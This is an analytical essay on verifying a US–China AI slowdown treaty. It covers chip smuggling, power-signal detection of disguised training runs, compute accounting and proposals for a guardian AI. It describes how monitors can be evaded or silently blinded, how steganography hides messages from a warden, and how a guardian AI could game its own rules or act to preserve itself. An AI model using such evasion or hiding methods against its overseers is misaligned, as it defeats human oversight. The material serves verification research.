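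The smugglers' methods were often simple. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, sellers used foreign shell companies and relabelled shipments as tea or toys. One order, for 2,400 chips worth $120 million, was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. Epoch AI still counts those chips as diverted, so the inspection apparently did not prevent the sale. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reports that American officials have also hidden location trackers in some shipments. A tracker shows where a shipment goes regardless of the smuggler's plan, but officials used trackers only on shipments they already suspected.

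A covert AGI project could be harder to detect than this trade, because a state wouldn't advertise and could buy all its chips through a few trusted people. But a treaty would commit both governments to opening their records, whereas the Chinese government opposes the export controls. If smugglers can move hundreds of thousands of H100e past current enforcement, the treaty's inspectors would need to do much better.

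### A located chip can have a hidden user

Even a perfect inventory would not show who uses each chip. A company can rent computing capacity in another country over the internet, so a chip can stay in its declared building while a foreign customer trains a model on it. Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its smuggling estimate because American rules generally allowed them when it published the figures in April 2026.

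ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* covers both supply and demand. One article counts the chips that Chinese companies have obtained by every possible route, and a companion article estimates how many they would need to train and serve their known models. A detector could compare the same two figures to look for computing capacity with no visible purpose. But a concealer could rent capacity through shell companies and give each one a plausible business, and inspectors would then have to examine what the computers were doing.

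### Six layers of verification

None of these methods is enough on its own, so Baker and colleagues propose six overlapping layers of verification. Together, the layers should verify that declared computing follows the rules and that nobody is secretly doing large-scale AI work, whether in one place or across scattered chips.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of what they run, for confidential analysis | Insecure chips may need replacing |
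| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and check it against the declared use | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices check that the declared work adds up to the total | Analysis probably needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal |
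| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare answers | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries find it hard to check the results |

Baker and colleagues believe that any one layer, if fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself. They treat satellite images and open sources only as supplements because these are less robust. The programmes that rely on people could start soon, but a capable state could probably evade the technical layers until researchers solve several hard problems.

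The protection from six layers depends on whether they fail independently. If they do, and each has a 30% chance of missing a violation, all six will miss it only 0.07% of the time. But a concealer will look for a plan that defeats several layers at once. For example, chips that never appeared in any record would have no tap, no sensor and no trustworthy security features. If the three technical layers always succeed or fail together, the chance that all six miss the violation rises to about 0.8%. If the other three also succeed or fail together, because a small, loyal staff can defeat them all, it rises to 9%.

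A concealer's planning ability matters most here. The concealer can't stop chips from producing heat, but can search for weaknesses that several layers share. The designers can do the same search before the agreement begins by asking another team to plan a violation, then fixing the weaknesses its plan exploits.

### How much computing could a state hide?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released *AI 2040*, a detailed plan for an agreement between the United States and China. The group describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises how it would control computing. The two governments would tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers. The governments would also trace existing chips through the makers' customer records, then move them to data centres that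 both sides can audit.

Some chips would escape detection. In a supplement on covert projects, the group estimates with 80% confidence that if China began a competent diversion effort one year before the agreement, it could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. Astral Codex Ten describes this, with rounding, as a plan that locates 98.5% of chips.

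The scenario assumes about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, so these shares come to between 200,000 and 2.8 million. The lowest figure is as much as Google's whole Omaha site had in September 2026. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100e, while the open projects use roughly 100 million for AI research. The group expects such a project to make slow progress because AI development depends so heavily on computing capacity. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

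The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the United States carries out the plan competently. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 is about 3% of the world's computing capacity, more than twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The two figures measure different things. Most smuggled chips probably went to ordinary companies, and a joint search of customer records might find many of them. But a government could use an existing smuggling network and start more than a year ahead if it expected negotiations.

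Critics can also question whether computing capacity is the right thing to measure. A hidden laboratory might rediscover efficient algorithms that the agreement had banned and do more with its chips than the open projects do. The group replies that the plan deliberately lets AI advance through more chips instead of better algorithms because algorithms, unlike chips, can leak to a covert project. This protects against leaks, but a covert project could still discover the algorithms independently.

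Other considerations make a covert project look less dangerous. Governments that sign such an agreement out of fear of AI might be too afraid to break it, although a state that fears AI may still want to be the only one that has it. The estimate of 0.1% to 1.4% also leaves out the possibility that spies could find the project after it starts. And if most chips wear out after only about five years, a project that needs more than a decade would have to replace its hardware at least once, giving the detector another chance to find it with each new delivery.

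Without "unambiguous evidence", a government might strongly suspect a covert project and still be unable to act. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, contrasts nuclear missile launches, which show up on radar, with dangerous AI development, where the evidence would be more like the verdict of a panel of experts who often disagree. A balance sheet with 500,000 H100e missing is clearer evidence, but it shows only that chips are missing, and the accused state can blame clerical errors or private thieves.

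To produce the estimate, the analysts had to model China's plan for concealment, including when it would begin, which chips it would take and what would give it away. Because they did this in advance, inspectors could use the results to decide which records to check without repeating the reasoning. The inspectors could therefore benefit from strategic intelligence without having any themselves. But the group admits that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that much uncertainty remains. If they left out a route, as American analysts left out calutrons, every inspector who relied on their model would miss it too.

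A concealer with very capable AI is the most likely to find such a route. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a superintelligent system might invent a new way to make advanced chips, in which case counting the output of fewer than 20 plants would no longer reveal how many chips exist. They think trying to design a system now that would withstand such an opponent is probably futile. Their warning applies to an AI already far beyond human ability, which the agreement is supposed to prevent anyone from building. A project that has not yet succeeded must rely on chips from existing plants, which inspectors can count.

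## Disguised computing inside declared data centres

Inspectors may have located every chip in a country and still not know what the chips are doing. The researchers in the disguised cold store could move to an ordinary declared data centre and describe their training run as a chatbot service, and the building would look normal. To find the project, inspectors would have to measure what the chips do, or make the operator report what the chips are used for and then check the report.

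### Why training looks different from serving

Serving a model, or inference, means running it to answer requests. The model produces a reply one word or part of a word at a time, and each takes one forward pass through the model. Training also starts with a forward pass, followed by a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's parameters should change, and an optimiser update, which makes the changes. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update is the clearest sign of training in the current a chip draws. The chip's power use dips briefly during the update, probably because the chip spends much of that time waiting for its memory.

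Training also takes more memory per parameter than serving. A chip that serves a model only reads the parameters, and often stores each one in two bytes. In a common training set-up, each parameter takes about 16 bytes, because the chips also keep the calculated changes and running averages of earlier ones. A model with 70 billion parameters would need about 1,120 gigabytes for training and 140 for serving. However, a busy service also fills its memory with the conversations in progress, so high memory use alone is weak evidence of training.

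During training, chips combine their updates to the model over the network, and each round can involve hundreds of gigabytes, while replies to users are tiny. Chips that jointly serve one large model also exchange a lot of data, but mostly with neighbours in the same rack. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* therefore considers unplugging the cables between racks, which would slow hidden training whether or not anyone detected it.

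This alternation between computing and exchanging data also gives training's power use a rhythm of about one cycle a second, which a meter on the whole building can pick up. Serving has no steady rhythm because requests arrive and finish at irregular times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes a method that follows the rhythm even when it drifts, such as when one slow chip holds up all the others. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false alarm rate of 1%. The strongest disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way.

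In small-scale tests, that disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same training result by 93–267%, so 10,000 disguised chips would achieve as much as roughly 2,700 to 5,200 undisguised ones. However, the power traces all came from a mathematical model, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

### Learning the difference from examples

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a close relative of the H100. They recorded its power draw for five seconds at a time while it trained or served 17 language models, or did one of 25 other things, such as idling. Chips also report their own power use, but the operator controls the software that reads it out and could replay old readings, which it can't do with an inspector's probe.

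A program reduced each recording to 30 numbers, most of which describe how strongly the current varies at different frequencies. The classifier was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that are each trained on a random part of the data and then vote. It first classified whether the chip was doing AI work and, if so, whether it was training or serving. It was right 97% of the time on models not in its training data.

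Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded training under four disguises, which slowed it by 28–69%. To test the classifier on an unfamiliar disguise, they trained it on three of them and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises when each was the unfamiliar one, but only 48–88% under the hardest, depending on the language model. When it was trained on examples of all four disguises and only the language model was new, it caught 86–100% under the hardest. An unfamiliar disguise is therefore a bigger problem than an unfamiliar model. They largely solved this problem by adding a rule that looks for the dip during the optimiser update, which raised detection to at least 98%, but they wrote the rule after seeing which disguise the classifier missed.

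### Checking a chip against its declaration

A detector that needs no examples of cheating would avoid this problem. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested one. The operator declares everything a chip will do, inspectors record the current it draws during that work, and a monitor later flags anything that looks different from those recordings.

Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one H200 chip for 23.4 hours, at about 200,000 measurements a second. The declared work was reading prompts, generating replies and idling. The forbidden work was training, either undisguised or under one of five kinds of disguise. All the AI work used a model of 168 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each window with 25 numbers.

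The detector was an isolation forest, a program that repeatedly splits a set of data at random until each item stands alone. Unusual items need fewer splits, so the number of splits gives each window a score for how unusual it is. Kimpson fitted the forest only to recordings of declared work, then used a second set of such recordings to set the threshold at the score that 95% of that set's windows stayed below. The monitor raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

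With complete recordings of the declared work, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained disguised training. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training among periods of serving. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the chip was idle for most of those hours and served for less than half an hour, which is too short to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour.

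Incomplete recordings caused two different failures. When Kimpson left out idling altogether, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. Inspectors would notice at once that such a monitor was useless. In another test, the forest learned only from reply generation, while the recordings that set the threshold also included idling. The forest scored idling as very unusual, which pushed the threshold above the scores for training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms, so it looked exactly like a working monitor on an honest operator's chip.

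An operator could cause a similar silent failure by running some training while inspectors make their recordings. Inspectors therefore need to witness the recordings and then test the monitor on known training work. The blinded monitor flagged only 0.17% of such work, so this test would have exposed it. But in other trials, a corrupted monitor caught ordinary training and missed a disguised run. The test must therefore resemble the disguise that inspectors fear, so they still need examples of cheating.

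Kimpson assumes that the operator can run any software but cannot touch the probe. None of the disguises tested adapted to the detector, and the tests left out the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp had found hardest to detect. A state would study the monitor and look for something it misses. A commercial service would also run many models under changing loads, and inspectors would have to record them all, preferably over several days. In one check, the detector flagged 29% of reply generation from other days when it relied on recordings from a single session. The experiment is good evidence that inspectors can monitor a short, stable list of permitted work, but weak evidence about a large data centre run by a determined state.

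### One real alarm in a hundred

An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. Ordinary computing unrelated to AI kept the alarm on 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but doesn't show that anyone broke the rules.

Violations are also likely to be rare. Suppose that one check in 10,000 concerns a real violation, and that the detector has a hit rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Then

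P(violation | alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 1%.

In a million checks, 99 alarms would be real and about 10,000 would be false. A second positive test with the same error rates would raise the probability of a violation to about 50%, and a third to 99%, but only if the tests err independently. An honest operator who forgets to declare a new model will set off the same monitor every time, so follow-up tests have to use a different kind of evidence.

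The number of chips makes this harder. At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore alarms from single chips, because a large training run would set off thousands together, but a routine software update might do the same.

Somebody then has to investigate. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends that the two sides agree beforehand on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure. The series should reliably end in a finding of either technical error or malice. The paper cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

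Inspectors can carry out many of these steps without a theory of the operator's motives. If the operator can produce a record of the job and inspectors can reproduce the result, they have explained the alarm. They have to judge motives when the record is missing, because they can't tell from the gap alone whether a disk failed or someone destroyed the file. They must consider what the operator could have gained by losing the record, and whether an innocent company might also withhold it to protect a trade secret. Saddam Hussein's officials, for example, obstructed inspectors when they had no weapons to hide, and analysts mistook this for evidence of weapons. An agreement could avoid the question by treating the loss of more than, say, 1% of records as a violation whatever the cause, but it would punish some honest operators for accidental losses.

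### Re-running the work and counting the hours

A classifier identifies work by what it resembles, so someone hiding forbidden work can try to make it resemble something else. Re-running the work makes this much harder. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that engineers could add quickly to existing data centres. Devices on the network cables capture evidence of what the servers did. The operator keeps the evidence but gives inspectors a commitment to it, a short code calculated from the data that would no longer match if anyone changed the data. Inspectors later pick some records at random. A secure computer examines these, partly by repeating the computation, and discloses only what both sides have agreed to.

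As with random visits to known sites, predicting the inspectors' suspicions doesn't help the operator, who must commit to every record before the inspectors randomly choose which jobs to re-run. But re-running recorded jobs can't reveal a job that nobody recorded, so inspectors also have to account for all the time that the chips were available.

For example, 10,000 chips provide 3.36 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the operator's records of work and idle time add up to 3.29 million, 70,000 chip-hours are missing, equal to about 208 chips running the whole time. The operator could exaggerate how long the declared jobs took, but re-running a few of them would show roughly how long they should take. It could also report busy chips as idle, but a power meter would show them drawing more power than idle chips do.

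*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every limit on AI research short of switching the chips off depends on verified disclosure of how companies allocate their compute. Without it, a company could follow the rules on monitored chips and break them on the rest.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turn the idea into a procedure for AI companies. A company logs every job with its chip-hours, its owner or user, and details such as the code and data it used. AI systems and human reviewers then separate jobs that help make AI more capable, called capabilities work, from the rest. In their example, capabilities work takes 66% of a company's computing when unrestrained and 20% under a slowdown. The company might publish its figures every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

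Each disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 research projects that the company had classed as non-capabilities work, picked at random in proportion to the computing they used. If a tenth of the computing classed this way was really used for capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96% of the time, though the auditor would still have to recognise it from the description.

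Dean and Larsen argue that this basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They worry most about capabilities work that a company runs on outside computers or labels as something else. Both can happen without explicit deception, since staff under pressure to meet a target may classify borderline projects generously. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under strong adversarial pressure.

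If that means 6% of a company's total computing, a company that reports using 20% for capabilities work might really be using 26%. That would still be a large reduction from 66%, so the audit could confirm that a slowdown was real. It would be much less reassuring about a covert AGI project, because 6% of the computing in a company with a million H100e is 60,000 H100e, far more than the cold store holds. The 6% is also an estimate for a proposed system, and it can't be confirmed until someone tries to cheat a working one.

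Part of the error arises because measurement can't settle whether a job counts as capabilities work, which Dean and Larsen admit is hard to define sharply. Re-running a job proves which code ran, but the same experiment might serve safety research or help to build a stronger model. To decide which, an auditor needs some idea of what the company is trying to achieve.

Cryptography could make the checks on individual replies stricter. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a model and later prove that a given reply came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help to verify limits on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the overhead is still 70 to 95 times, so proving even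 one reply in a hundred would nearly double the computation needed for serving. A proof also covers only the reply, so inspectors would still need to account for the remaining chip-hours. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes replacing re-running with proofs of this general kind if they become practical.

### Should verification start with serving?

Researchers disagree about which kind of computing to verify first. Inference-only verification tries to establish that chips only serve permitted models, which would suit a worldwide pause on training. Training verification checks that training stays within agreed limits, such as a cap on computing. It is harder but would let some training continue. The *AI 2040* plan recommends starting with inference and adding verified training later.

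In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (1 December 2026), Lui warned against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification. She doesn't consider the approach useless, nor does she propose going straight to training verification.

Starting with inference is attractive because the permitted work is easy to specify. Inspectors need a list of approved models, and they can re-run a sample of replies to check that one of those models produced them. But inference can also contribute to training. Dean and Larsen count generating training data as capabilities work, along with the practice attempts that a model makes during reinforcement learning. An approved model can do both through ordinary inference. If the results then go to an undeclared site that trains a new model, re-running replies won't reveal the violation, because every reply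 will match. Inference-only verification therefore also needs controls on what leaves the data centre.

It isn't ready in any case. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out three measures and argues that at least one would have to work for inference-only verification to slow training substantially:

- accounting for more than 95% of the chips' computation
- wiping their memory every few minutes, which would delete any half-trained model
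- re-running outputs strictly enough to cut the capacity for smuggling out data to below 0.01%

Its author knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, also concludes that the tools aren't ready to deploy. On this view, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen.

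AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments needn't wait for the technology, because American and Chinese inspectors could work inside the leading AI companies with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and computing records. Inspectors would probably catch more than a power meter could, because they could learn what an experiment is for by reading the team's messages. But this access would expose nearly everything the companies want to protect, and Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that states may refuse an agreement on those terms. The technical tools are mainly a way to reduce that exposure.

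### What the designers must foresee

The designers need much less foresight if they list what is allowed instead of every way to cheat. Kimpson cites research on network security that found abnormal behaviour is hard to detect when normal behaviour is open-ended. If operators must declare all their work, any undeclared work counts as an anomaly, and no one has to imagine its purpose in advance.

Preparing for particular disguises causes more false alarms. When Kimpson tried Gargiulo and Kulp's method on the new recordings, the version with examples of disguised training caught all three runs in which training ran alongside serving, but it also flagged every window of honest prompt reading as training. The version without them flagged only 2.4% of prompt reading but missed one of the three runs completely.

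Once the designers have chosen the permitted work, the signals and the thresholds, the system's tasks are mechanical. It measures current, compares scores, samples records at random, repeats computations and adds up hours, and it can do all of this without modelling the operator's plan. People still have to maintain it, because each new declared model needs fresh recordings, and a new training method may lack the rhythm or the dip that the old detectors rely on.

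An AI that keeps inventing new disguises would help a concealer less against re-running and accounting than against classifiers. Even well-disguised training takes chip-hours, which must either be recorded as work that inspectors can repeat or be missing from the total. Designers who expect a superior opponent should therefore rely mainly on these checks and use classifiers to decide where to look first. The hidden work would then have to fit within the accounting error or pass as permitted research, and in the second case investigators would need to understand what the researchers were trying to do.

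## Proposals for a guardian AI that detects but does not plan

Even with sensors and audits, inspectors still have to make some judgements about what people are trying to do, and an AI could help with those too. Writers who propose a guardian AI usually also want to give it the power to stop whatever it finds. How dangerous a guardian would have to be depends on whether its designers can separate detection from planning and enforcement.

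### Two designs for a nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) proposed a temporary guardian AI for a world that he thinks cannot stop developing dangerous technology. He calls the guardian mildly superhuman, although it might be as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to worldwide online and physical surveillance, and would control a huge number of robots, along with factories, vehicles and buildings.

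Seven preset goals would govern the AI nanny's choices. One is to prevent technologies, including a rival AI, that would threaten its ability to carry out the others. It would also help to end disease and scarcity, avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose, and consider suggestions from thoughtful people that it had misread its goals. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. The last two would discourage it from changing its goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence. A journal version, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012), also considers a nanny that would hold back far more intelligent AI forever.

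Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, considers Goertzel's guardian too intelligent to control easily and proposes using narrow AI instead, meaning systems that each handle one kind of task. Their power would come from data and other resources, not general reasoning. His "AI Police" would identify the people and companies doing illegal AI research and put monitoring instruments in every research centre capable of it. He cites Palantir as an existing tool, software that searches large databases for hidden connections between people. New Orleans used it to pick out potential criminals for closer monitoring.

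| Function | AI Nanny | Narrow AI Nanny |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Worldwide surveillance | Programs that find patterns in large databases, and instruments in research centres |
| Predicting | Its own general intelligence | Simulations of the world and its people, and "oracles" that advise on one field |
| Planning | The same general intelligence, serving seven goals | Programs that win strategic games |
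| Enforcing | Robots, factories, vehicles and buildings | A superpower's government, perhaps with drone swarms |

In Goertzel's design, the same intelligence interprets the surveillance and decides how to respond, so nobody could remove the planner and keep the detector. Detection and planning are easier to separate in Turchin's scheme. He says systems for gathering and analysing information could become AI Police directly, whereas a program that wins at nuclear strategy could not. His scheme needs strategic planners mainly because it begins with a nuclear superpower using narrow AI to take over the world. Turchin doesn't recommend this takeover and would much prefer states to set up a United Nations committee on global risks, though he thinks the committee would still need AI Police. If governments agreed to the policing, most of the planning would be unnecessary.

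The AI Police would still need to predict, since Turchin expects it to stop bad actors in advance. He also describes a dilemma for any world government that relies on narrow AI. Without more advanced AI, the government may fail to foresee new dangers, but if it develops more advanced AI, it must then control it. This dilemma is close to the argument that a detector needs strategic intelligence. That argument applies to ways of hiding that nobody has thought of yet, and much less to a hidden building that gives off heat.

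### Is a safe guardian easier to build than a safe superintelligence?

Turchin credits Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) with the objection that a superintelligent nanny would bring back all the problems of controlling a superintelligence. In a comment on *LINK* (Althaus, 2011), a forum post about Goertzel's proposal, Vladimir Nesov said a nanny seemed even harder to build than a "friendly AI" (a superintelligence that reliably acts on human values). He argued that the usual arguments about danger apply about equally to both, and that the nanny's designers must also get it to carry out one specific wish.

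Another commenter, jimrandomh, argued that capping the guardian's intelligence helps little if it still controls the world. The meaning of its goals could change as the world changes, even if it never rewrote them. It could get around the rule against unpopular actions by splitting an objectionable action into innocent-looking pieces, or by presenting the action in a way that nobody minds. The rule about considering suggestions would give people a way to change its goals for the worse.

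Goertzel had already heard the claim that a nanny is harder to build than a friendly AI, and he called it "wholly implausible". A self-improving AI has to keep its goals through repeated redesign, and its makers are trying to create something massively more intelligent than themselves. The nanny's makers avoid the problem of preserving goals through redesign, and they aim for a smaller gap in intelligence. He conceded that nobody can specify the nanny's goals precisely, but thought the alternatives were worse.

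Goertzel is probably right that a system that doesn't redesign itself is easier to build than one that does. But his critics have the stronger argument about safety, because the problems jimrandomh lists arise from the guardian's power to act, whether or not it improves itself. For the same reason, their objections are much weaker against a system that only detects. A program that scores buildings for signs of hidden computing doesn't need a rule about what most people would oppose, since it takes no action. It can still be wrong, but people can check a building before acting.

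Nesov also warned that the proposal was vague enough to "shroud many AGI projects". Under a treaty, a state could describe its forbidden project as work on a guardian. Turchin expects the Narrow AI Nanny to come from a secret programme, most probably in the US National Security Agency or the Chinese government, where the other side's inspectors would look for violations. An agreement that allowed a highly intelligent guardian would therefore need a second detector to watch the first. A detector built from power meters and ordinary classifiers avoids this problem because building it requires no forbidden research.

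### When the concealer is a more capable AI

Somebody asked Goertzel how the nanny would recognise and stop a technology more intelligent than itself. He replied that the nanny would be significantly smarter than people, like a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. That answers the question only if people alone plan how to hide the project, and a state's planners might have an AI that plans better than the nanny.

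Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if an observer can't hold all of its possible strategies in mind. In the extreme case, the observer wouldn't recognise a winning strategy even when shown it. For example, people in the 11th century who were given a sketch of an air conditioner wouldn't see that it could cool a house, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. An inspector might likewise not understand a hiding method invented by an advanced AI, even when shown the blueprint.

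An observer who looks in the right place can see an action's effects without reproducing the reasoning needed to predict it. If somebody switched on an air conditioner, an 11th-century visitor would notice the room getting colder and could feel hot air coming out of the machine outside. Similarly, a child can't predict Deep Blue's chess moves but can see that it has just taken a queen.

Observers can learn something about a machine without knowing its purpose. In a thought experiment in Arbital's entry on Vingean uncertainty, people find an alien machine and recognise that its cables carry electricity efficiently. Similarly, inspectors who found an unfamiliar machine drawing 100 megawatts inside a cold store would know that it needed explaining.

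The concealer's best response is to avoid the places where the detector looks. Yudkowsky gives the example of noughts and crosses, in which even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. A program that could reach the internet might still win by paying a bystander to punch the other player. A concealer that can't defeat a power meter might similarly bribe the person who reads it or break into the computer that stores the results. The inspectorate's designers can't list every such move, but they can reduce the number available. For example, they could have two inspectors from rival countries read each meter and keep the meters off any network.

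A surprising action is also hard to interpret when the opponent may be a better planner. Arbital's entry compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue, which chooses each move at random using the probabilities an observer would assign to Deep Blue's moves. The observer predicts both programs equally badly. But an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a bad one, while an unexpected move by Deep Blue is probably better than the moves the observer expected.

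An inspector who notices a company making a strange purchase doesn't know whether it was a mistake or part of a clever plan. A mistake is usually likelier because violations are rare. The purchase is reason enough to find out where the goods went, but not to assume a clever plan.

### Messages that no detector can recognise

Some concealment leaves no measurable trace, and a more intelligent detector is then no better at finding it. The clearest examples come from steganography, the practice of hiding a secret message inside an innocent one. In the standard scenario, two prisoners plan an escape by letter while a warden reads everything they write and will punish them for any sign of a secret message.

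*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) credits Cachin with perhaps the first treatment of this problem in terms of information theory. In his 1998 model, the warden has to decide which of two probability distributions a letter came from. *P* gives the probability of each possible innocent letter, and *Q* gives its probability when the prisoners are hiding something. The difference between them is the relative entropy

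*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ (*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)),

where the sum runs over every possible letter *x*. If *D* is zero, the distributions are identical, and any test will flag guilty and innocent letters equally often. If *D* is small, a warden who never accuses an innocent writer must miss at least a share 2^(−*D*) of the guilty letters. When *D* is 0.1, that is 93%. The limit holds for every possible method of reading the letters, so a brilliant warden can't beat it.

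The prisoners can get close to this limit only if they know what innocent letters look like. Cachin assumed that each part of the innocent correspondence was drawn independently from a fixed distribution. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* extends perfect secrecy to correspondence in which each part may depend on a limited number of earlier ones. It also proves that some assumptions about the innocent correspondence are unavoidable.

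*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) gives a method that needs less knowledge of the source. The prisoners, Alice and Bob, share a secret key. To send a 1, Alice drafts an ordinary letter and puts it through a function that uses the key and outputs 0 or 1. If the output is 1, she sends the letter, and otherwise she drafts another. This takes about two drafts for each hidden bit, and Bob recovers the bit by applying the same function to the letter he receives. Alice hides the message only by choosing which drafts to discard. The warden doesn't see those drafts, and every letter he does see is one she might have sent innocently.

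The proof depends on several conditions:

- One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers rely on this, but nobody has proved it.
- Alice and Bob share a key that the warden doesn't have.
- Alice can draw as many independent innocent letters as she needs from exactly the right distribution.
- The innocent letters are varied enough that no single letter ever has a probability of one half or more.
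- The warden has limited computing time and can't simply try every key.

Hopper and colleagues call the sampling of innocent letters the weakest point. A person who writes several drafts may not be able to make them independent, and a real warden could exploit this. Intelligence can therefore help a detector only if the concealer falls short of these conditions.

The warden can still defeat the prisoners without detecting anything, by replacing every letter they send with a new, innocent one that doesn't carry the hidden message. Hopper and colleagues mention that censors in the Second World War sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random for this purpose.

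A covert AGI project could use steganography to hide its orders and reports, so even a superhuman guardian might learn nothing from reading its emails. The training run is much harder to hide this way. To hide a message, the sender only has to throw away some drafts, whereas training uses chips and electricity that an honest business would have used for something else. To disguise the run, the project would need its power use, purchases and staffing to follow the pattern of an innocent business.

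The amount of data a project has to hide also matters. If it trained one model at several sites, the sites might have to exchange updates of about 2 gigabytes, or 16 billion bits. At one hidden bit per message, even 20-byte messages would add up to 320 gigabytes of innocent traffic for each update. Better schemes hide more in each message, but none can hide more information than the randomness of the innocent traffic allows. Inspectors can therefore limit the hidden data by limiting the traffic, without having to recognise what is hidden. Wiping chips' memories every few minutes would work similarly.

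### A simulated race between hiding and finding

Better AI could help both concealers and detectors, so the balance between them may change. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, by David Allison and Stephen Herzog, simulates this for secret nuclear programmes over ten years. The technologies that help a state hide start with a score of 20, and those that help others detect it start with 50. If *G* is the hiding score minus the detection score, the chance of detecting a programme is

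0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + *e*^(0.4*G*)).

The 0.1 represents a chance of discovery that no technology can remove. When detection leads by 10 points, the formula gives a 98% chance of detection. At equal scores the chance is 55%, and when hiding leads by 10 points it is 12%. Because the chance drops so sharply over this range, the results depend mainly on when hiding overtakes detection.

Hiding improves along an S-shaped curve that levels off at 120. At first it doubles every three years, every 25 months or every seven months, depending on the scenario. Detection improves in steps, gaining 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7 with ordinary investment. With a crash programme, it gains 12 points in year 1 and 10 points in each of years 3 and 6, and the formula becomes steeper. States start secret programmes at an average rate of one every 20 years. In some runs, this rate rises up to fourfold once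 hiding is far ahead of detection, because more states are tempted to try.

The table gives the chance that at least one secret programme goes undetected within ten years.

| Hiding initially doubles every | Ordinary investment | Crash programme | Ordinary investment, states tempted | Crash programme, states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
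| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

A crash programme is very effective when hiding improves slowly, but it barely helps at the fastest rate of improvement. With a seven-month doubling time, hiding overtakes detection after about 1.4 years instead of 1.1 without the programme, a gain of only about four months.

Detection also succeeds only narrowly in the slowest case. After ten years, the detection score is 82 and the hiding score is about 80. If hiding kept improving along the same curve and detection got no further upgrade, hiding would overtake detection about four months later. Detectors would need to keep improving, and a single large investment doesn't ensure that.

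Allison and Herzog assumed the growth rates, basing them on things like the spread of 3D printing and the pace of AI models, because nobody has measured how fast concealment improves. Their equations don't include false alarms, and they exclude AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Their claim that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios also seems to be wrong, since their formula implies a reduction of less than 6%.

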